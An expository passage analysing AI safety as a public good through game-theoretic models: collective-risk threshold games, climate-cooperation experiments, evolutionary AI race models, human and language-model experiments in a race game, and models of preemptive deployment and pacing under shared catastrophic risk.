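Blomquist and colleagues apply three categories from the study of public goods to AI safety. A weakest-link good depends on the least careful participant, as when a disease spreads from the country with the poorest surveillance. A single best-shot good needs one success that everyone can then use. An aggregate-effort good needs many contributions that add up to a target. Blomquist and colleagues think different parts of AI safety belong in different categories and therefore need different policies.

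If any one careless developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe, AI safety would be a weakest-link good. Requiring everyone to contribute, so that $n^* = N$, represents this but assumes that one careless developer is as dangerous as six. A model could instead give each careless developer an independent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out all six endowments, and let each developer remove its own share of the danger for 10 million.

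| Chance that each careless company causes the disaster | Total risk if all six are careless | Saving from being careful if the other five are careful (millions) | Saving if the other five are careless (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 20.0 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 95% | 40.0 | 3.1 |

If each careless company has a 20% or 40% chance of causing a disaster, the companies face a coordination problem. A company keeps more money on average by being careful if the others are careful, but not if they are all careless, because one of them will probably cause the disaster anyway. At 5%, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish company always keeps more on average by being careless, even though each would keep 90 million if all were careful and only about 74 million on average if none were. Which game the developers are playing therefore depends not only on whether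 any single developer could cause a catastrophe, but also on how likely each careless developer is to cause one.

The 5% case is close to a linear public good, in which each act of care lowers the risk a little and there is no threshold. Companies would take care only if subsidies, penalties or liability for harm changed their payoffs.

Fewer contributors might be enough if a leading coalition could protect everyone else. Its members might use their own systems to detect and block attacks by other people's AI. Or they might be the only developers able to build the most dangerous systems, in which case their restraint would be enough at first, but the required number would rise as others caught up. But ordinary precautions, such as testing a model thoroughly, often protect only against a company's own mistakes.

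Blomquist and colleagues also consider whether some states are a "privileged group", a term for actors that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. A powerful state might set and enforce safety standards out of self-interest and protect others as a result. They warn that states acting alone could also intensify competition between them.

Their examples of a best-shot good are advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as specified) and in making AI systems robust. One company's discovery might be enough, as in the first row of the earlier table. Even then, each company would prefer that another pay for the research. If they chose independently, each would contribute with probability 27.5%, and there would be a 14% chance that nobody contributed.

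A discovery also has to reach the developers who need it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research can improve an AI system's capabilities, so its owner may not want to share it. Careless developers may also not adopt a discovery that makes their systems slower or more expensive. So research that begins as a best-shot good can lead to a weakest-link problem.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest the joint development of safety standards as an example of aggregate effort. Broad participation matters because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. It is unclear whether such work has a sharp threshold. A standard might become useful only once most large markets accept it, or each new country might add a little protection.

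A disaster that starts inside one laboratory seems closest to the weakest-link case, where every laboratory must cooperate, while a coalition might be able to defend everyone against some kinds of misuse. The required number of contributors may therefore depend on the danger, and nobody yet knows what it is for the worst dangers.

### Uncertainty about the threshold

Not knowing the threshold can remove the incentive to contribute. Suppose the six companies agree on the expected loss of 50 million but think every threshold from one to six is equally likely. One more contribution then has a one-in-six chance of being decisive, however many others contribute. It saves the contributor an expected 8.3 million but costs 10 million, so nobody contributes. Four contributors would guarantee success if the companies could narrow the threshold to two, three or four. Each of the four would then have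 a one-in-three chance of being decisive, which is worth about 16.7 million, so none would want to drop out.

Uncertainty about the damage is less of a problem. If the expected loss is equally likely to be 20 or 80 million, a risk-neutral company treats it as 50 million.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this difference in experiments about climate change. Fear of crossing a known threshold helped groups cooperate, even when players were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. When players were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

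Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how small that uncertainty had to be. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15 from a separate fund. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges of how much they would give.

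The average threshold was always 150 chips, which a group could reach only by buying some of the expensive ones. In one version the students knew the threshold was exactly 150, while in the others it could be anywhere within a range, with every value equally likely.

The theory predicts a sharp dividing line. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is $W$ chips wide, one more chip within it lowers the chance of the loss by $1/W$, which is worth $15/W$ euros to the buyer. Buying it therefore pays only if

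$$W \le \frac{15}{0.95} \approx 15.8$$

A range of 145–155 is narrow enough, but 140–160 is too wide. The extra chips would still be well worth buying for the group as a whole, because each one protects all ten members.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
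| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145–155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg report that only one of the 30 groups with wider ranges lowered the chance of the loss, and only by 7%. Many students in these groups still contributed their ten cheap chips, but this was not enough.

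The experiment strongly supports the prediction that a modest increase in uncertainty can destroy cooperation. It does not show that cooperation always requires uncertainty this small, because the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been at about 158 chips, and even the range of 100–200 would have been narrow enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

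A similar limit applies to the six companies. When every threshold in a range is equally likely, the number of possible thresholds must not exceed $rm/c$, which is five in the worked example. If the expected loss were 70 million, each contribution would save the company making it about 11.7 million, even if all six thresholds were equally likely. Every company would then contribute regardless of what the others did. Uncertainty can help cooperation when the danger is great enough, because no company can assume that its contribution is useless or unnecessary. Developers who fear a very large loss have less need to know the exact threshold than the students did.

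### Early warnings

Climate scientists hope to detect signs that a tipping point is near, which would reduce uncertainty about where it lies. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the uncertainty stayed the same throughout the game, whereas a real warning would arrive after years of decisions made without it. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this kind of warning with 240 people in Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025).

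Participants played a version of Milinski's game with 40 Australian dollars each. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of the money its members had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these less informed groups unexpectedly learned that it was within a narrower range.

| What the group knew | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
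|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 throughout | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.4 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109.4 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124.2 | 61% |

The precise warning led groups to contribute significantly more in the second half of the game than groups that received no warning. The vaguer warning had no significant effect. The rise in the probability of success from 42% to 61% could be due to chance, since each version had only ten groups.

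Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed success, which was $22 per person, or $2 more than a fair share of the average threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues see the shortfall as a failure to take precautions, but free riding also explains it. If all six players paid $22, each would keep $18. A player who paid $20 while the others paid $22 would keep $18.50 on average. But if all six reasoned this way and paid $20, each would keep only $11 on average.

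Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that a warning may need to narrow the uncertainty to somewhere between 10% and 30% of the threshold value. These percentages are a poor guide to other problems because Hurlstone and colleagues describe both $108–132 and Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 145–155 chips as 10% uncertainty, although the width of the first range is 20% of its average threshold and the width of the second is only 7%. The games also had different costs and losses, which change how much uncertainty players can tolerate.

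Warnings can also come too late or be wrong. The best evidence about a threshold may come only when it is too close to avoid, and a signal can be missed or be a false alarm. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold remains uncertain, countries need to enforce cooperation in other ways. They cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

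For AI, an equivalent warning would have to show how much precaution is enough and how many developers must take it. Tests of dangerous capabilities mostly don't provide this information. A test showing that a model can help attack a power grid may change people's estimates of the risk $r$ and the damage $m$, but it doesn't show whether three careful companies out of six would be enough.

To estimate that number, researchers would need to study what happens when some developers take precautions and others don't. They could let an unsafe system attack a realistic copy of a computer network, for instance, and see whether defences built by careful developers stopped it. If one unsafe system could always get through, every developer able to build such a system would have to contribute. If the defences held, a coalition might be enough. Researchers would also need to estimate how soon developers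 outside the coalition could build similar systems. (The capability level at which AI becomes dangerous is a different threshold, which matters more in race models.)

Developers' contributions would be harder to measure than those in the experiments, where every chip counted the same. A month of delay, a security team and a set of tests have no common unit, and the value of each depends on what the other developers do. Even a very accurate warning about the danger from AI could therefore leave developers unsure how much they had to do to avert it.

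## What a shared disaster changes in an evolutionary AI race

Unlike the threshold game, the race model of Han and colleagues rewards a company for finishing its AI before its rivals, and safety work is a disadvantage mainly because it slows a company down. In both models, strategies spread by imitation. In one version of the race, a disaster caused by one company also hurts its rivals, but this does not make the race a collective-risk game, because a safe company still has no way to prevent a rival's disaster.

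### A race between two teams

Two teams must each complete $W$ rounds of development. In every round, a team either follows safety precautions (SAFE), at a cost $c$, or ignores them (UNSAFE), which costs nothing and multiplies its speed by $s$. A team that is always unsafe needs only $W/s$ rounds. The teams divide a market worth $b$ per round in proportion to their speed, and the first team to finish wins a prize $B$, which is split equally in a tie. A team that is always unsafe loses all its gains with probability $p_r$, and one that skips precautions half the time runs half that risk. Inspectors may catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing from the market in that round.

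Han and colleagues include three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market. In their main example it averages 100 per round, while the whole market is worth 4 and precautions cost 1. Leaving out the market and the cost of precautions gives these payoffs, as multiples of $B/W$:

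| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| **Always unsafe** | $(1-p_r)s$ | $(1-p_r)s/2$ |

The factor $s$ appears in the bottom row because the model compares average payoffs per round, and an unsafe team collects the prize in fewer rounds.

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if $1/2 > (1-p_r)s/2$, which simplifies to

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

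This does not mean that safety will spread. To find out whether it does, Han and colleagues check which strategy is risk-dominant, meaning that it is more likely to take over a population of the other than to be taken over by it. In a large population, this is the strategy that earns more against an even mixture of the two. Safety is risk-dominant if $1/2 + 0 > (1-p_r)s + (1-p_r)s/2$, or

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

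With $s = 1.5$, the two risk limits are 0.33 and 0.78. The dilemma zone lies between them, where the teams would be better off if both were safe but unsafe development spreads. Below 0.33, the teams do better by being unsafe, and above 0.78, safe development spreads without intervention. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race improves the teams' welfare only in the dilemma zone. In their simulations, unsafe teams dominate at a risk of 0.6, and safe and conditional teams dominate at 0.9.

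The lower limit depends heavily on how much speed is worth in the model. A prize won in two thirds of the time is worth 1.5 times as much, which makes sense if the winner can go straight on to another race of the same kind. If the prize comes only once and winning it early adds little to its value, the factor $s$ drops out of the bottom row of the table. Two safe teams then do better than two unsafe ones at any positive risk, and the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 0.67. The case for leaving low-risk races alone is therefore weakest for a single race to a transformative technology. That case is also based only on the racers' own payoffs and leaves out harm to the public.

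The dilemma zone contains two different games. At a risk of 60%, an unsafe team gets 0.6 against a safe rival and 0.3 against an unsafe one, while two safe teams get 0.5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since being unsafe pays more whatever the rival does. Once the risk passes $1 - 1/(2s)$, or 67%, a team facing a safe rival does better by staying safe, and the race becomes a stag hunt. Safety then spreads if the share of safe teams in the population exceeds

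$$\frac{s(1-p_r)}{1-s(1-p_r)}$$

This tipping share falls from 60% at a risk of 75% to 18% at a risk of 90%. Convincing each team that its rival will be careful could therefore be enough when the risk is near the top of the dilemma zone, but not when it is lower.

### More teams

With $N$ teams, the lower limit of the dilemma zone stays at $1 - 1/s$, because both a fully safe and a fully unsafe field divide the prize equally. The upper limit rises to

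$$1 - \frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

The term $H_N$ comes from the unsafe teams' shares of the prize. A lone unsafe team takes all of it, two take half each, and so on down to $1/N$ each when all $N$ teams are unsafe. A safe team gets $1/N$ if all the others are safe too, and nothing otherwise.

The table applies these formulas with $s = 1.5$. The middle column gives the risk above which no team would gain by becoming unsafe if all the others were safe.

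| Teams | Risk needed to keep a safe field safe | Upper limit of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Races with more teams are more dangerous because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from everyone else. If 90% of the population is safe, a safe team has a 10% chance of facing at least one unsafe rival in a two-team race and a 34% chance in a five-team race. The temptation to cut corners also grows with the number of teams. If all its rivals are safe, a team that cuts corners increases its share of the prize from a half to the whole in a two-team race, and from a fifth to the whole in a five-team race.

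Near the upper limit, a small change in risk can reverse the outcome. With five teams per race, a population of 100 and the imitation strength of the main two-team simulations ($\lambda = 0.1$), the model's formulas imply that the population is unsafe more than 99% of the time at $p_r = 0.93$ and less than 1% of the time at $p_r = 0.95$. The switch is abrupt partly because Han and colleagues assume that random changes of strategy are very rare. One strategy nearly always takes over before another appears, so the population is rarely mixed. The much noisier process that LaCroix and Mohseni used would make the switch more gradual.

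Race models with many competitors existed before 2020. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first AI and skimp on precautions to get there. It calculates a Nash equilibrium instead of simulating imitation. According to its abstract, extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More hostility between teams can also increase the danger, and more information about the other teams increases it too. The number of players is therefore not the main difference between race models and the threshold game, although more players can make cooperation harder in both.

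### When the disaster also hits safe teams

The shared-disaster variant in the supplement adds a parameter $\gamma$, the fraction of its payoff that a safe team loses when an unsafe rival has a disaster. At $\gamma = 0$ the disaster affects only the unsafe team, and at $\gamma = 1$ the safe team loses its whole payoff too. A safe team's payoff against an unsafe rival is multiplied by $1 - p_r\gamma$, and all other payoffs stay the same.

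In short races, a shared disaster makes almost no difference. A safe team with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it can lose only its small market earnings in the disaster. In the main example, those earnings are 0.6 per round without inspections, against about 50 for a team that shares the prize with a safe rival. The limits of the dilemma zone do not change, and Han and colleagues found little difference between their simulations at $\gamma = 0$, 0.5 and 1.

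In a long race, the prize is so distant that market earnings matter more, and a shared disaster can take those earnings from safe teams. With the same market, costs and speed, and no inspections, a safe team earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, before allowing for disasters. The table shows how high the risk must be for the two cautious strategies to be risk-dominant over always being unsafe.

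| Share of safe teams' earnings lost ($\gamma$) | Always safe | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 33% |
| 1 | 74% | 50% |

The more of the loss that falls on safe teams, the higher the risk must be before safe behavior spreads. Imitation depends on relative success, so safe teams gain an advantage when a disaster ruins only unsafe teams, but not when the disaster is shared. Suppose a team's rival is unsafe and $\gamma = 1$. The team keeps its earnings with probability $1 - p_r$ whether it is safe or not, so it always does better by being unsafe, which earns 2 per round rather than 0.6. With personal disasters, staying safe against an unsafe rival has the higher expected earnings once the risk exceeds 70%.

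*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) later reached a similar result for a different kind of race. In its model, a catastrophe that hits all players equally cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy its AI, so the size of the catastrophe does not deter them.

The conditional strategy succeeds partly because the main model gives it no risk of disaster against an unsafe rival, even though it is unsafe in every round but the first. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* states a rule that would explain this, in which the risk depends on how often the winning team skipped precautions. A conditional team never makes up the ground it loses in the first round, so it never wins against an unsafe rival. In a long race it can therefore earn nearly as much from the market as its rival without the danger. If it ran the same personal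 risk as its rival, that risk would have to be above 50% for the strategy to be risk-dominant, the same threshold as when the disaster is shared ($\gamma = 1$).

Han and colleagues report that shared disasters raise welfare in long races, because more teams develop quickly where the risk is low enough for speed to be worthwhile. Their measure of welfare is narrow because it compares populations in which everyone is safe with populations in which everyone is unsafe, which leaves out cases where an unsafe team ruins a safe one. It also ignores customers and bystanders. They also suggest that holding unsafe teams responsible for bad outcomes would limit unsafe behaviour, at least in long races. If an unsafe company had to compensate its safe rivals in full, $\gamma$ would in effect return to zero. This could work for an ordinary accident, but not for one that left nobody able to pay.

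The variant also assumes that a second unsafe team adds nothing to the first team's danger. If each unsafe team independently had a chance $p_r$ of causing a disaster that ruined everyone, two unsafe teams would survive with probability $(1-p_r)^2$. In a long race, a team with an unsafe rival would do better by staying safe once $p_r$ exceeded 0.7, because its caution would reduce the shared risk. In a short two-team race with $s = 1.5$, the dilemma zone would run from $p_r = 0.18$ to $0.71$. In that race, unsafe development would still be each team's best reply to an unsafe rival, because a safe team would have no chance of winning the prize.

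### How the race differs from the threshold game

In the six-company threshold game, the third contribution protects all six companies, including the three that contribute nothing. A safe team in Han and colleagues' race cannot protect the others in this way. Its precautions remove only the risk from its own work, so if a rival is unsafe, a shared disaster is just as likely as before. The shared-disaster variant therefore spreads the loss across the group without giving the group any way to avert it.

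Because a single contribution can be decisive, the threshold game can also sustain a stable mix of contributors and free riders, which the short race cannot. In the race, safety becomes more attractive as more rivals adopt it, since a safe team can win a share of the prize only if every team is safe. Populations therefore end up entirely safe or entirely unsafe, apart from random switches. In a high-risk race, a temporary subsidy that pushed the share of safe teams past the tipping point could make everyone safe.

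Both models can have a tipping share. An early contributor in the threshold game needs others to help avert the disaster, while a safe team in the race needs its rivals to be safe too so that it doesn't fall behind. The short race is therefore more like a threshold game in which everyone must contribute, even though one team's precautions don't protect another.

The threshold game leaves out speed, the prize and the order in which companies finish. It therefore fits the researchers in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, who are deciding whether to follow a norm, better than it fits companies that might lose a market by delaying a product. Adding a prize to the six-company example shows how much these omissions can matter. Suppose again that three contributors are needed and that failure carries a 50% chance of total ruin, but that the companies that skip safety work now finish first and divide a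 prize of $V$ million dollars.

With exactly three contributors, each of them keeps 90 million. If one stops contributing, it joins three others in dividing the prize, but everyone then faces the 50% chance of ruin. It can expect to keep

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(100 + \frac{V}{4}\right) = 50 + \frac{V}{8}$$

million. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if the prize is below 320 million. Above that, no company will supply the decisive third contribution, even though it would save all six from a 50% chance of ruin. For large prizes, a model without a race would greatly overstate the companies' willingness to pay for safety.

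### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of the race on people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step per round, and unsafe development by 1.5. Payoffs per round ranged from 0.6 to 2.4, as in the long-race example above. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied won 50 each.

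Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out that player's payoff. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the player had been unsafe in every round. All the risk was private, so the experiment did not test a shared disaster.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both are always safe | Expected points each if both are always unsafe |
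|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher levels, pairs had a lot to gain if both developed safely. But participants often chose unsafe development even at 90%, and the planned comparison found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

The rules may explain much of the weak response to risk. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win and carries only a small part of the maximum risk. It raises a player's expected payoff from 59 points to about 102 when the maximum risk is 60%, and to about 97 when it is 90%. The higher maximum therefore barely reduces the incentive to be unsafe once, although a rival who retaliated would reduce the gain. In real AI development, one badly chosen shortcut might account for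 most of the danger, which would make occasional carelessness much less attractive.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were ahead tended to be safer when both had just played safe, but this was barely statistically significant in one full analysis and not significant in the other. Fernández Domingos and Han chose all these analyses after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against treating the associations as causal. Still, the results suggest that making companies' precautions visible could have mixed effects, since a player who sees a rival cut corners may do the same.

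Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results, with a fourth strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The best fit required imitation 200 times weaker than in their reference case, along with more random switching. The model could match the broad pattern across the three risk levels. However, because the noise was so strong, the match gives only limited support to the idea that people were learning the most successful strategy.

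### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) had seven language models play the same race in August 2026 and compared them with the July participants. Over the first five rounds, 56% of people's choices were unsafe. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

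The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk when each raced a copy of itself. Each figure comes from ten races. The bottom row gives the evolutionary model's predictions at its reference setting, as Pham and colleagues reconstructed it.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% risk | Unsafe at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
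| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

None of the five models showed anything close to the predicted collapse in unsafe behaviour between 60% and 90% risk. The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, but the two GPT models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5, tested separately, was unsafe in almost every choice at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was mostly safe at 60% too. It therefore tended to choose whichever strategy, always safe or always unsafe, would earn more if both players followed it.

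A model could match the human average and still behave differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe in 54% of its early choices, almost the same as the human figure, but its rival's last move barely predicted its next one. Individual people also varied far more than repeated runs of one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the early rounds into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human participants, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A simulation that filled an AI race with copies of one model would miss most of this variety.

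The prompt could matter more than the rules of the race. When it described a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also tested whether a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may understand the game much better, but we can't tell from an unsafe choice alone whether a model weighed the danger or misunderstood the state of the race.

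Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its choices, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, as Han and colleagues' theory might suggest it would. But the market stayed the same size as players were added, so when everyone played safe, each player's earnings per round fell from 0.33 with three players to -0.2 with five. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of more rivals from that of a less profitable market.

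## Whether racing still pays when the racers share the catastrophe

A catastrophe that would destroy both racers doesn't always give either of them a reason to stop. If one is racing anyway, the other has to consider how much danger it would add by racing too. Depending on how much it would add, the contest can be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, or a game in which holding back is best whatever the rival does.

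### How the risks combine

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one, and so on. A player that starts the process gains a benefit of 1, which the other player does not share, and causes an expected damage of $h$ to both players.

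In one version, the risks add up, so two racers cause twice the expected damage of one. With $h = 0.75$, the payoffs are:

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **A holds back** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player that races adds 1 to its own payoff but subtracts 0.75 from both players' payoffs. Racing therefore leaves a player 0.25 better off whatever the other does, so both race and end with −0.5, when they would have had 0 if neither had raced.

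In the other version, one racer already brings the whole risk. This would be the case if such processes either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. With $h = 1.5$, the payoffs are:

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **A holds back** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This game is a stag hunt, in which A should hold back if B does and race if B does. Once B races, A faces the same danger either way, and racing at least brings A the benefit.

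The two tables also differ in the amount of damage, which matters as much as how the risks combine:

| Expected damage from one racer | Risks add up | One racer brings the whole risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race and are better off for it | Both race and are better off for it |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race and are better off for it |
| Above 1 | Both hold back | Stag hunt |

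Mutual restraint is stable in both versions once $h$ exceeds 1. When the risks don't add up, mutual racing becomes stable as well, so a player that would never race alone may race because its rival does. (Games in which both race and prefer that to mutual restraint are called Deadlock. A single round of the race that Fernández Domingos and Han tested has this form until the risk of a setback is included.)

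Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. Suppose each racer independently has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. A second racer then adds 90% as much risk as the first, and the game is a stag hunt only if $h$ is between 1 and about 1.11. If $h$ is higher, holding back is best even when the rival races. The argument that "they will do it anyway, so we might as well" therefore requires both that the catastrophe be shared and that the two projects be dangerous for much the same reason, so that they would fail together.

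The second version is the collective-risk game with $n^* = N = 2$. Holding back counts as contributing, the benefit given up is the cost of contributing, and $h$ corresponds to $rm/c$. The tipping share is therefore $1/h$, or 67% when $h = 1.5$. The additive version is the linear public good from the first section, with a multiplier of $F = 2h$.

Conitzer finds the racing equilibrium odd and compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is that flammable, one candle is enough to burn it down. If one neighbour lights candles anyway, the other may as well do the same, but it is hard to see why either would start. Conitzer's best explanation is habit. Both used to light tiny candles that did no harm, and now only large ones are for sale. AI developers may likewise expect each other to press ahead because they always have.

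### Deploying before a rival does

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan analyses the moment when either of two identical states could deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. With probability $a$ the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and this probability rises with the time spent on safety research. An aligned system is worth $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$. A misaligned one costs each state $D$. Only the leader pays the deployment cost, $I$. The expected payoffs are:

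$$\text{Leader: } (1-S)aV - (1-a)D - I \qquad \text{Follower: } SaV - (1-a)D$$

The expected cost of ruin, $(1-a)D$, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)a}$$

however large $D$ is. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, deploying it costs 10, ruin costs 100 and the follower gets nothing. Leading then beats following once $V$ exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects to gain overall only if $V$ exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states deploy there despite expecting a loss. A larger $D$ widens it by raising the upper limit and leaving the lower one unchanged.

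At $V = 20$, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. Tan gives no payoff for the case in which neither ever deploys. If that is worth 0, and each state is equally likely to be first when both try to deploy, the full game is:

| | B deploys | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys** | −17, −17 | −14, −20 |
| **A waits** | −20, −14 | 0, 0 |

This is another stag hunt. Tan can ignore the size of the catastrophe only by comparing being first with being second and leaving out the possibility that nobody deploys. If A expects B to wait, the harm from a catastrophe gives A a strong reason to wait too. Tan justifies the omission by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should take the other's acceleration as given.

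Tan's conclusion has better support than this assumption alone if both states expect $V$ to pass 37.5. They then know that someone will eventually want to deploy even without a rival, so each may want to move just before the other, and then just before that, until neither holds back. Whether this happens depends on how fast $V$ grows, how much safety improves in the meantime and how heavily the states discount the future. Tan's thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, and the paper leaves the best time to deploy to later work.

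The cancellation also requires both states to be equally likely to cause ruin. If a state thinks it is safer than its rival, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy first. In the example, a state that puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 70% would rather lead than follow at any positive $V$. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If each state believes it is the safer one, fear of the catastrophe speeds up the race.

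Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize. If the follower received 40% of it in the example, leading would beat following only above $V = 62.5$, the point at which deployment benefits the two states together. The second is a liability that falls on the leader alone, which Tan calculates must be $2D$, or 200. This amount assumes the leader pays only if its system proves to be misaligned. But Tan suggests that the leader post the money as collateral and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whatever the outcome. If the forfeit were certain, 40 would be enough, because the amount would not have to allow for the 80% chance of never paying.

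### Two firms and an advancing safety threshold

In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms respond to each other as they choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may occur at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by a smaller amount, as its rival's capability rises.

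The analysis covers two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses when to slow down and let it do so. Once level, the firms advance together at the speed of the safety threshold. If they are level but already above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up, unless it is too far behind.

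The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. The risk is constant above the threshold, and the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances. A year of racing multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 55%, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

| Chance of disaster per year above the threshold | Stable patterns | Longest wait that level firms will accept | Longest detection delay at which pacing survives |
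|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing | none | none |
| 14% | Racing or pacing | 1.0 years | 7 months |
| 26% | Racing or pacing | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 45% | Pacing | 2.8 years | no limit |

At 5%, both firms make more money by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to agree to pace. The public might still prefer pacing, since the firms count only their own profits. In the middle rows, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but each will race if it expects its rival to. At 45%, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race from every position.

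The leader matters because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. When the firms are level, one that slows down alone removes no risk, as in Conitzer's second version. In the terms of the threshold game, two firms must cooperate. When one firm is ahead, only the leader must, because it can limit the danger by itself until its rival catches up.

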